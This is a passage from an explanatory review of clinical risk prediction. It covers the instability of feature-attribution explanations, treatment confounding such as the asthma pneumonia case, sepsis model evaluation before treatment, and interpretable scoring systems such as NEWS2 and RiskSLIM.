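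Other researchers compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of one patient. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found almost no correlation between the two methods' feature rankings on hospital triage data. Most features had SHAP values close to zero, so much of the SHAP ranking may have been arbitrary. *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (2023) found much better agreement for individual patients, with rank correlations of 0.69 for features that raised the predicted risk of death and 0.82 for features that lowered it. But the researchers calculated these correlations only for features where both methods agreed on whether the feature raised or lowered the risk, which left out the most serious disagreements.

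### What retraining changes

Retraining can change the score as well as its explanation. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained models on Stanford records to predict emergency admissions within 30 days. They trained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the retrained models ranked patients differently. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of patient pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For diabetes admissions, tau averaged 0.59 for neural networks, meaning two versions ordered roughly one pair in five differently, and 0.91 for logistic regression. The gap was much smaller for emergency admissions of all kinds, where tau was 0.93 for neural networks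 and 0.96 for logistic regression.

Some hospital studies report very stable factors. *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, a 2026 study of patients with diabetes, found the same top five features in 98.3% of runs on resampled data. In *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026), the importance of 17 features had a rank correlation of 0.865 between two patient datasets. Both figures describe averages over many patients, which can stay the same while individual lists change. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models for intensive care, most of the 64 studies that reported an explanation method had the same limitation, because they ranked features for the whole population.

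Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how stable the lists were for individual people, though in credit and income data and a diabetes dataset of only 392 people. They either retrained the model or kept it fixed and drew a new set of 100 background people for SHAP. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than changing the background on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. For one neural network on 45,000 credit records, the top feature for the same person and the same model differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. On the diabetes data, the top feature kept its place in about 96% of runs.

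If a hospital always used the same background patients, Tree SHAP would return the same list every time for the same model and record, but the choice of background would still be arbitrary. Hwang and colleagues replaced the background with a few typical cases, which made the lists much more stable. On the credit records, however, the top three factors then differed substantially from those calculated with the full data in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

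Better software can't remove the instability that comes from correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties: it reflects how much the model relies on each feature, it stays the same after retraining, and it puts every pair in order. The reason is that if creatinine and urea are interchangeable, one good model will rely more on creatinine and another more on urea. A ranking that reflects the model will therefore change with retraining unless it leaves the two tied.

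The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Gradient-boosted models, such as XGBoost, add trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Once the first tree has used creatinine, urea adds little. Caraker and colleagues derived that the favored feature's importance can exceed the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this is about 5. Random forests, which train their trees separately, divide importance more evenly between the two features. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

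### How the list changes when the patient does not

A ward patient's pulse may be recorded every few hours and their lactate only once. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* that most explanation methods for time series assume regular measurements. Developers often handle irregular data by building a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each hour, then filling the gaps.

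One common way to fill empty hours in the grid is to carry the last value forward. If lactate was 3.5 at 6 a.m., the grid also contains 3.5 at 7, 8 and 9 a.m. The largest contributor may then be "lactate at 9 a.m.", a result that the nurse won't find in the record. The copies are perfectly correlated, so models can divide the weight among them as arbitrarily as between creatinine and urea. Carried values also expire. eCARTv5 drops lactate after 24 hours, so a high result can disappear from the list at 6 a.m. the next day without a new blood test.

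Some models treat a missing value as information instead of filling it in. At the Mayo Clinic, Brown and colleagues built one XGBoost model that accepted missing vital signs and another that replaced them with the population median. The two were almost equally accurate, with AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.837. A missing heart rate can itself raise or lower the first model's prediction, whereas an explanation of the second model's prediction would use the median heart rate as if it had been measured in the patient. Counts of measurements, which filled several places in the Queensland lists, pose a related problem because they partly reflect how worried the staff were.

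The time window each feature covers also affects how stable the list is. If a patient's breathing rate peaks at 2 a.m., the feature "highest breathing rate in the past day" keeps that value until 2 a.m. the next night, even if the patient recovers by morning, and then drops suddenly. The Stanford models used longer windows, so a diagnosis from 20 days ago counted as one feature in this month's prediction and a different feature in next month's.

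Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, looked at changes over much shorter periods. Their neural network predicted circulatory failure within 12 hours from 231 features recorded every five minutes. They applied 14 explanation methods to two intensive care patients. With the methods that explain each time step separately, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, the contributions changed markedly between two steps five minutes apart. Both patients were already in circulatory failure and were unlikely to have changed much in that time. The gradient and SHAP methods also attributed most of the prediction to the current moment and almost none to the hours before.

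This is weak evidence about how often lists change abruptly. Yadav and Subbian judged the lists for two patients by eye and reported no measure of the change. Their prediction task also excluded patients already in circulatory failure, so the chosen moments may not represent the model's normal use. Lists should sometimes change quickly, for instance when a patient starts to bleed.

### Attempts to make the lists steadier

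Grouping related measurements works well in the kidney example, where "kidney function" gets 1.2 in both models and stays at the top. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a time series into stretches of consecutive measurements that each get a single contribution, and *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups both variables and stretches of time. Someone still has to choose the groups. A group with many members is more likely to reach the top, and if lactate is correlated with blood pressure but belongs to another group, credit can still shift between them.

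Another remedy is to average the contributions from many retrained models. Caraker and colleagues found that averaging at least 25 reduced the rate at which pairs switched order to below 1%. The number needed is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between two features' average importance and $\sigma$ is how much the gap varies between models. If the variation is three times the gap, this gives about 25 models. If the gap is zero, no number is enough and the display should show a tie.

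In the kidney example, if retrained models rely mainly on creatinine as often as on urea, each has an average contribution of 0.6, and lactate comes first with 0.8. Grouping creatinine and urea puts kidney function first instead. Both lists are stable but have different top items, so a hospital can't choose between them on stability alone.

Averaging also creates a mismatch if the hospital calculates the score with one model and the list with 25. The list could then include urea when the model behind the score ignores it. It would be better to average the predictions too, which also makes the scores more stable. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found that this raised Kendall's tau for emergency admissions from 0.93 to 0.98. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a 2026 study of fracture surgery, averaged each patient's SHAP values over ten fitted models.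 These studies tested averaging on data and did not test it with clinicians.

Trends may be easier to check than contributions. Retraining the model doesn't change a chart of recorded values, although the model may still determine which charts appear. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) recommend showing, for example, that a patient's level of consciousness fell steadily for six hours instead of marking only the latest value. They offer this as a design principle and did not test it. All 39 clinicians in the deterioration study had a table of values over time for every case, so the study can't show whether the table helped.

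Time-aware attribution methods change how contributions are calculated. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapted TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, to stays of different lengths and to models that make a new prediction at each step. Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask, a grid of importance weights. One such method, Dynamask, penalizes sudden changes in the weights between neighboring times. Its results looked smoother for the two patients they examined, but the penalty would smooth them even if the model's own calculation changed suddenly.

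Yeo and colleagues tested several such methods on five neural networks and two intensive care databases. They replaced the data that each method ranked highest with the patient's nearest other measurement of the same variable, then recorded how much the prediction changed. A larger change suggests that the method found data the model used. Dynamask scored 0.012 to 0.034 and TimeSHAP 0.009 to 0.029, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for data chosen at random. Both scored below integrated gradients, a simpler method, on all five networks. TSR, another method for time series that rescales gradient-based contributions, scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on all five.

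*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the problem comes from scoring each feature at each time separately. These scores can't show how a value at one time affected other variables later, and time-aware versions of these methods have the same limitation.

Yeo and colleagues tried to address this problem by learning a dictionary of 1,280 patterns from a trained network's internal calculations. Each pattern combines a few variables with the periods when they matter, and a language model names it. A second component picks the patterns that drive one patient's prediction. The method scored highest on four of the five networks but did badly on the fifth. It was only partly stable, since matched patterns shared 77% of their variables after complete retraining.

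Yeo and colleagues also showed their results to four hospital clinicians, who gave a sample of 30 pattern names average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The clinicians compared 50 pairs of written explanations, one based on the patterns and one on integrated gradients. Most preferred the patterns for clinical reasoning and usefulness for action, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. The advantage came largely from the names, since the patterns no longer clearly beat the ordinary contributions in a separate test without names.

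## Can a factor list show that a model has learned the effects of treatment?

A stable, correctly calculated factor list can still mislead, because the patients in the training data received treatment. If good care saved most patients with a certain condition, a model can learn that the condition lowers risk. This is called treatment confounding, in which a feature seems protective or dangerous because of the care that patients with that feature received. The best-known example comes from pneumonia research in the 1990s.

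### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their 1997 paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from up to 46 findings, such as age, asthma, breathing rate and blood test results. About 11% of the patients died.

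All of these patients had been in hospital. To use the predictions for sending people home, the researchers had to assume, as they acknowledged, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have produced better data, but they considered that unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

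One of the eight models was a set of if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give the example that a patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. The clinicians in the group wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die. Tuned to that level, the rules marked 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. But those were deaths under hospital care, and the data couldn't show how many of the 1,521 would have died at home.

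Neither paper mentions a rule about asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described it almost two decades later, and Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. The program had learned a true pattern in the data: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. According to the 2015 paper, these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than average. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), a set of lecture slides, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 46 findings include neither the type of ward nor how long the patient had been ill, so a model built on them couldn't separate these two explanations.

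The most accurate models were neural networks. On one pneumonia dataset their AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, although on the 14,199 patients the difference was only about 0.02. The group decided against using the networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the asthma error could be fixed, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but the researchers were more worried about errors they didn't know of. If the rules contained the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it too. It might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received more aggressive care, and nobody could easily check whether it had. The group chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because they could change its weight for asthma.

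Their caution looks justified. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, on the same 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk, suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The group had missed them because the rule learner produced no rules about either.

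### How an accurate model can misdirect care

The following invented hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients and sends everyone with asthma to intensive care.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Place of care | Intensive care | Ward |
| Deaths | 8 (4%) | 64 (8%) |
| Deaths if all had been on a ward | 30 (15%) | 64 (8%) |
| Model's prediction | 4% | 8% |

The hospital's records contain the deaths that occurred, but not the 30 that would have occurred if the asthma patients had been treated on a ward. A model trained on these records correctly predicts 4% and 8%. Its predictions will also be right for next year's patients, as long as the hospital treats them the same way.

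If the hospital uses the predictions to decide who needs intensive care, the asthma patients will go to the ward because they have the lowest predicted risk, and 30 of them will die instead of 8. This causes 22 extra deaths, even though the predictions matched the test data perfectly.

Correcting the model would make it look worse. With asthma as the only feature, the AUROC is 0.55. Raising the prediction for asthma patients to 15% lowers the AUROC to 0.45 on the same records, and the corrected model predicts 30 deaths where only 8 occurred. A hospital that chose by measured accuracy would therefore choose the uncorrected model, even though it is dangerous.

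Whether 4% is a mistake depends on its use. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer needs the 4% because it predicts how many asthma patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor considering a different kind of care needs the 15%.

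### Test orders as signals

Doctors' decisions also affect the features themselves. In the pneumonia data, a blood urea value of zero meant the result was normal or missing. The additive model gave these patients a lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect for 272 laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They first looked only at whether a doctor had ordered each test, not at its result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the order alone was associated with three-year survival for 233 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die within three years. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and other tests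 that doctors typically order at routine checkups.

The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. Timing is informative because doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. had a lower three-year survival rate (85.4%) than those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. (91.4%).

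These figures probably overstate the effect on a single ward, because the data mix inpatients with clinic patients, who account for most tests at 4 p.m. Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained only part of the association with the hour. The amount of data is also informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that surgical patients in a high-severity class had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class.

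In sepsis, the most informative orders are blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, because clinicians often order them when they already suspect the condition. These orders are especially useful to a model because of how developers define the start of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many developers use as the moment to predict. During those hours, clinicians who have already recognized sepsis may place many of these orders, and a model can learn that the orders tend to come before the patient meets the definition.

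Some current products still use these inputs. A clearance document from the FDA (2026), the US medical device regulator, describes a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health with 115 inputs, including procedures, medications and requests for specialist consultations. The tool shows clinicians a summary of factors that may have contributed to the warning. The document compares it with an older product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which is only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Since every patient who gets an ImmunoScore has a culture order, the order can't raise one patient's score above another's.

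### The Epic sepsis model before treatment

If a sepsis score mainly reflects what clinicians already suspect, it should predict poorly from data recorded before they act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using Epic's first sepsis model, which recalculated its score every 20 minutes. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cutoff, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs.

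| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the first culture, lactate, antibiotic or fluid order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance, because its positive predictive value of 5% is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis. The last two rows differ so much because in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

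When Kamran and colleagues excluded scores by the type of order they followed, the AUROC fell most for blood cultures, from 0.62 to 0.53. Excluding only the scores after a fluid order barely changed it. An alert that came after the first tests but before treatment could still be useful, because it might speed up the antibiotics. But the AUROC was only 0.55 for scores before the first antibiotic or fluid order.

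The model's dependence on clinicians' orders probably explains only part of the drop. The researchers also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Early prediction is hard for any model, since the record contains less data and the patient may not look very ill yet. Using each patient's highest score may also add to the drop, because a patient whose treatment starts three hours after admission has had fewer chances to reach a high score than someone who stays for a week without sepsis.

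The study covers one medical center and an old version of the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports Epic's reply that other organizations have used the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. The model could have those effects even if its score detects nothing early, for instance if alerts remind a busy team to finish a treatment it has already considered. But a hospital that buys a sepsis model to find patients clinicians have missed would get little from one that performs like this.

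### What one patient's list can reveal

A reversed sign is the easiest problem to see. In the invented hospital, the average risk is 7.2%, so asthma contributes −3.2 percentage points for a patient who has it, and its bar in a bar chart would point towards lower risk. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could spot the mistake, but only if the patient has asthma and the doctor reads that far down the chart.

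Many displays leave out bars for factors that lower the risk. Suppose a fuller model adds 5 points for the same patient's fast breathing, 3 for urea and 2 for age, and subtracts points for asthma, giving a total risk of 14%. A list of risk-raising factors would contain breathing, urea and age, which are all medically reasonable. It would not show that asthma lowered the score, or that the risk would be above 17% without the asthma term. The patient displays in Caruana and colleagues' own paper have this limitation, because they show only the six terms, out of 4,456 in the model, that most raised each patient's readmission risk.

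Alerts make the problem worse because treatment confounding often makes a risk look too low, and a patient whose score stays below the alert threshold gets no list. The Pittsburgh group found the asthma pattern by reading the whole model's rules, and Caruana and colleagues found the chest pain pattern by looking at their own model's curves, so neither discovery came from an explanation of one patient's prediction.

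Even a visible protective factor can be hard to interpret. In the readmission model, having around 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues explain that many of these patients come to the hospital once or twice a week for dialysis and receive their regular care there. A planner who saw the low score and cut back the visits might remove the care that kept the patient from being readmitted.

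An effect spread over many proxies is much harder to find. Suppose the record has no entry for asthma, but eight other features are associated with it, such as inhaler prescriptions, wheezing, past courses of steroids and visits to a lung specialist. If the model splits the −3.2 points equally among them, each contributes −0.4. None of them would appear in a list of five factors, and in a complete chart each would look unimportant. Grouping them would reveal the effect, but someone would first have to suspect that they belonged together.

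Other factors look medically sensible but partly reflect what clinicians already suspected. Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 4% risk when nobody has measured lactate, 9% when lactate is normal and 14% when it is 2.6. A lactate of 2.6 adds 10 percentage points compared with no test, and the list shows it as a worrying blood result. But a normal result would have added 5 points, so half of the contribution comes from the decision to order the test. The doctor who ordered it may take the list as independent support for their suspicion, even though that suspicion led to the order and so raised the predicted risk.

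A single list can't show whether the model is responding to the lactate result or to the decision to order the test, because high lactate is a real sign of danger and belongs on the list either way. A doctor might notice the problem after seeing a normal lactate raise another patient's score. Developers could also split the feature into "lactate ordered" and "lactate result". An item such as "antibiotics started" is easier to discount because it clearly records a treatment.

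Age can hide the same kind of effect. In the pneumonia model, the age curve jumps slightly at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, although the jump may also be an artifact of the model. A factor list would show only that the patient's old age raises the risk, which nobody would question.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy for a sepsis score is to remove treatments and orders from the inputs. At Michigan this would have reduced accuracy only slightly, since the model without any orders had an AUROC of 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria, compared with 0.62 for Epic's model. The remaining inputs would still reflect some of the clinicians' suspicion, for example through how often nurses measured vital signs. Filling in missing results doesn't fully hide the pattern of testing either, as the 2026 cancer study *Routine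 laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges about its own model.

This remedy does not help the asthma patients, because the pneumonia models had no treatment inputs to remove. Treatment influenced those models by changing the patients' outcomes. Removing asthma as an input is not enough either. In the invented hospital, the model would then predict a 7.2% risk for everyone, less than half the 15% risk that asthma patients face on a ward. In a real model, wheezing and chronic lung disease would also take over part of asthma's effect after retraining.

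Editing the trained model avoids that second problem. In an additive model, an expert can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The other curves keep the shapes they had when asthma was in the model, so wheezing doesn't absorb the missing effect. Caruana and colleagues also center each curve on zero, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. But the records don't contain the 15%, so the expert has to estimate the new value from medical knowledge, and the edited model will look less accurate on the old data. Editing also works only for patterns that someone has found, and reading every curve is much harder with 4,456 terms than with the 56 in the pneumonia model.

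A more direct approach is to predict the risk under a stated treatment. An ordinary model mixes the treatments that patients happened to receive:

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(\text{death} \mid x, a)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's data and $a$ is the place of care. For the asthma patients, the probability of intensive care is 1, so the sum is their 4% death rate in intensive care. A doctor considering the ward needs the risk for $a$ = ward, but none of the asthma patients were treated there, so no one can calculate that risk from these records alone.

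A few exceptions would not necessarily help. Suppose doctors had sent 20 of the 200 asthma patients to a ward because they looked well, and one of them died. The estimated risk of death on the ward would be 5%, but only because the doctors had picked the healthiest patients. A model can correct for this if the record contains what the doctors saw, but records often don't. A 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues describes a plan to build models of this kind with data on patients treated in hospital and at home, which would at least cover both options, but it doesn't report carrying out the plan.

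Testing a model on scores from before treatment, as Kamran and colleagues did, requires only the times of orders and can be done even if the model's workings are secret. It is probably the best check for a sepsis score, though the time of an order only approximates when a clinician became worried. The test would not have caught the asthma error, because doctors would use the pneumonia model when a patient arrived, and the intensive care that distorted its predictions came later.

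Cooper and colleagues also proposed a trial that would randomly give some clinicians access to the predictions and compare how their patients fared. Doctors would still decide where to treat each patient, unlike in a trial that assigns patients to hospital or home. The trial could reveal harm from a treatment effect that nobody had thought to look for, but only after some patients had been exposed to that harm.

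## Are simple scoring systems better than explaining a complex model?

The Pittsburgh researchers could change the asthma weight because logistic regression is an interpretable model, simple enough that a person can read its whole calculation. Hospitals already use many models like this, often as tables of points that a nurse can add up by hand. If such a model predicts as well as a complex one, a hospital may not need feature attributions.

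The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) is a points table for detecting deterioration in patients. NHS England requires it in ambulances and acute hospitals, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 systematic review. The table below shows how an invented patient scores on the official chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

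| Measurement | Patient | Range on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 26 a minute | 25 or more | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 92–93% | 2 |
| Air or oxygen | Oxygen | Oxygen | 2 |
| Systolic pressure | 98 | 91–100 | 2 |
| Pulse | 115 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 38.1–39.0 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **12** |

Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) explain in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* that a total score of 7 or more requires an emergency response and continuous monitoring.

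The points column shows how the score was calculated, so it also explains the score. If the pulse fell to 105, it would score 1 point instead of 2 and the total would be 11. No measurement here changes the points for another, so Shapley values, replacing one value at a time and the other methods compared earlier would all give these same points when the baseline is a patient who scores zero. The chart has one exception, a second saturation scale for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide. On that scale, the points for a high saturation depend on whether the patient is receiving oxygen, and this patient would get 1 point for saturation instead of 2.

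The NEWS2 table is also crude. Breathing rates of 25 and 40 both score 3, and a systolic pressure of 100 scores one point more than 101. Joshi and colleagues note that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory tests. At a threshold of 5 points, NEWS2 has a sensitivity of 72%, and staff have to evaluate 8.2 patients for each one who deteriorates, according to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, a 2025 review protocol.

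### Curves and learned points

A generalized additive model replaces the steps of a points table with a curve for each feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the curve for feature $i$. The optional last sum contains terms for pairs of features. Suppose the constant is −2.5, which alone gives a risk of 7.6%. If a patient's breathing rate adds 0.6 and their lactate adds 0.9, the total is −1.0 and the risk is 27%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

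Explainable boosting machines, a common version, build the curves from small decision trees trained on one feature at a time in rotation. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a 2025 study, used them partly because trees can reproduce sudden jumps in risk that smoother curves miss.

Other programs learn points tables from data. *AutoScore* (Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) ranks the variables with a random forest, cuts each one into ranges and fits a logistic regression to the ranges. It then divides all the weights by the smallest and rounds, so weights of 0.20, 0.46 and 0.94 become 1, 2 and 5 points. The developers choose how many variables to keep, and clinicians can move the cutoffs to familiar values before a final test. With nine variables, the table predicted deaths among intensive care patients about as well as a logistic regression with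 24 (AUROCs of 0.780 and 0.778).

Rounding can lose accuracy, so RiskSLIM, the method in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), searches directly for the best whole numbers:

$$\min_{b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_k\,(b\cdot x_k)}\bigr)+\lambda\,\|b\|_0$$

The points $b$ are whole numbers from −10 to 10, $x_k$ is patient $k$'s data, and $y_k$ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term grows when predictions are wrong. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature with nonzero points, so a feature enters the table only if it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$.

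This search is slow for large problems. *FasterRisk* (2022) finds good approximate answers within minutes and produces many tables for experts to choose from. It also divides the total by a number learned from the data, so that 5 and 9 points can stand for weights of 0.5 and 0.9. A later version, described in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), lets users limit the number of variables and set the direction of some variables' effects, for example so that lower blood pressure never reduces the predicted risk.

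### The case against explaining afterwards

The best-known argument for using simple scoring systems comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin, who also worked on RiskSLIM and its successors, argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would match the complex model everywhere, so it would be a copy of the model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where.

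This objection applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which fit a second, simpler model. SHAP values always add up to the prediction, but they leave out information. In the earlier sepsis example, lactate and heart rate together raised the predicted risk from 4% to 30%, and their SHAP values were 16 and 10 points. A different model, in which lactate always adds 16 points and heart rate always adds 10, would give this patient the same score and the same list. But for a patient with high lactate and a normal heart rate, the first model predicts 14% and the second 20%. A doctor couldn't tell from the list which model the hospital has, but could from a points table.

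Rudin also argues that complex models are hard to combine with knowledge from outside the database. A doctor treating a frail 90-year-old can see that NEWS2 doesn't include age or frailty, and can treat the patient as higher risk than the score indicates. With a 97-feature model, the doctor would have to guess how much the score already accounts for them.

Her third point is about data errors. In her example, a criminal justice score with more than 130 inputs, mistyping 1% of entries would put a mistake in more than half of the completed forms. At the same rate, only about 7% of NEWS2 totals would contain a mistake, although a single mistake can matter more in a score with few inputs.

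A hospital would not adopt a readable model that missed many more patients than a complex one. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features. She reasons that many different models often fit a dataset almost equally accurately, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one. She presents this as a likely explanation but does not prove it. She proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a weaker alternative, she proposes that they require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable models.

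One reply is that additive models miss combined effects. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), Lou, Caruana and Gehrke found that additive models without pair terms were significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. In the sepsis example, an additive model that is exactly right when neither value or only one is abnormal predicts 25% for a patient with both, but the true figure is 30%. A pair term of 0.23 would correct this, but 97 features have 4,656 possible pairs, which is too many terms to be practical to read.

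Scoring tables can be too long even without pairs. One of Zhu and colleagues' tables uses 15 variables, most of them split into several ranges. A total of 67 points means a 50% risk of death. A doctor could check any row, but few could keep the whole table in mind. Rudin herself cites the estimate that people can handle about five to nine items at once.

### What readability costs in accuracy

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on ordinary wards, using 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The scores were used to predict death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care. The AUROC was 0.895 for eCARTv5, 0.831 for NEWS2, 0.829 for the original NEWS and 0.808 for Epic's Deterioration Index.

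The next table shows their results per 1,000 admissions, in which 46 patients deteriorated. The researchers chose each lower threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, and each higher threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7.

| Score | Lower threshold: patients with an alert | Of the 46, caught | Higher threshold: patients with an alert | Of the 46, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
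| eCARTv5 | 203 | 39 | 129 | 35 |
| NEWS | 318 | 39 | 142 | 31 |
| NEWS2 | 295 | 38 | 139 | 30 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 335 | 38 | 105 | 25 |

At the lower threshold, a hospital that used NEWS instead of eCARTv5 would have alerts for about 115 more patients per 1,000 and catch the same number of deteriorating patients. At the higher threshold, it would miss four more deteriorating patients. Both are substantial drawbacks. However, NEWS did better overall than Epic's commercial score, so a hospital could choose a less readable model and still get worse predictions.

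There are reasons for caution. Developers of eCART co-wrote the paper. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from the records, whereas Epic's score was in use at the time and may have influenced who went to intensive care. The paper also mentions two other studies in which Epic's score appeared to do better than NEWS.

More importantly, eCARTv5 and NEWS differ in the data they use as well as in readability. eCARTv5 uses trends and dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks, and Edelson and colleagues credit these as well as the type of model for its better performance. They didn't test an additive model with the same inputs, so the 115 extra alerts from using NEWS aren't necessarily due to its being readable.

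Joshi and colleagues' results from a hospital in Wigan, England, suggest that the extra data matter a great deal. Their model is a Cox regression, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does, but it includes laboratory results, frailty and changes over the past 12 hours. At its highest alert level, 60% of alerts were correct, against 16% for a NEWS2 of 7 or more. The researchers also tried random forests and XGBoost, which did worse than NEWS2. The 60% probably overstates the model's performance, because they set the highest level to maximize precision, and at a much lower threshold the model performed about as well as NEWS2. The test group was also small, with fewer than 100 deteriorations.

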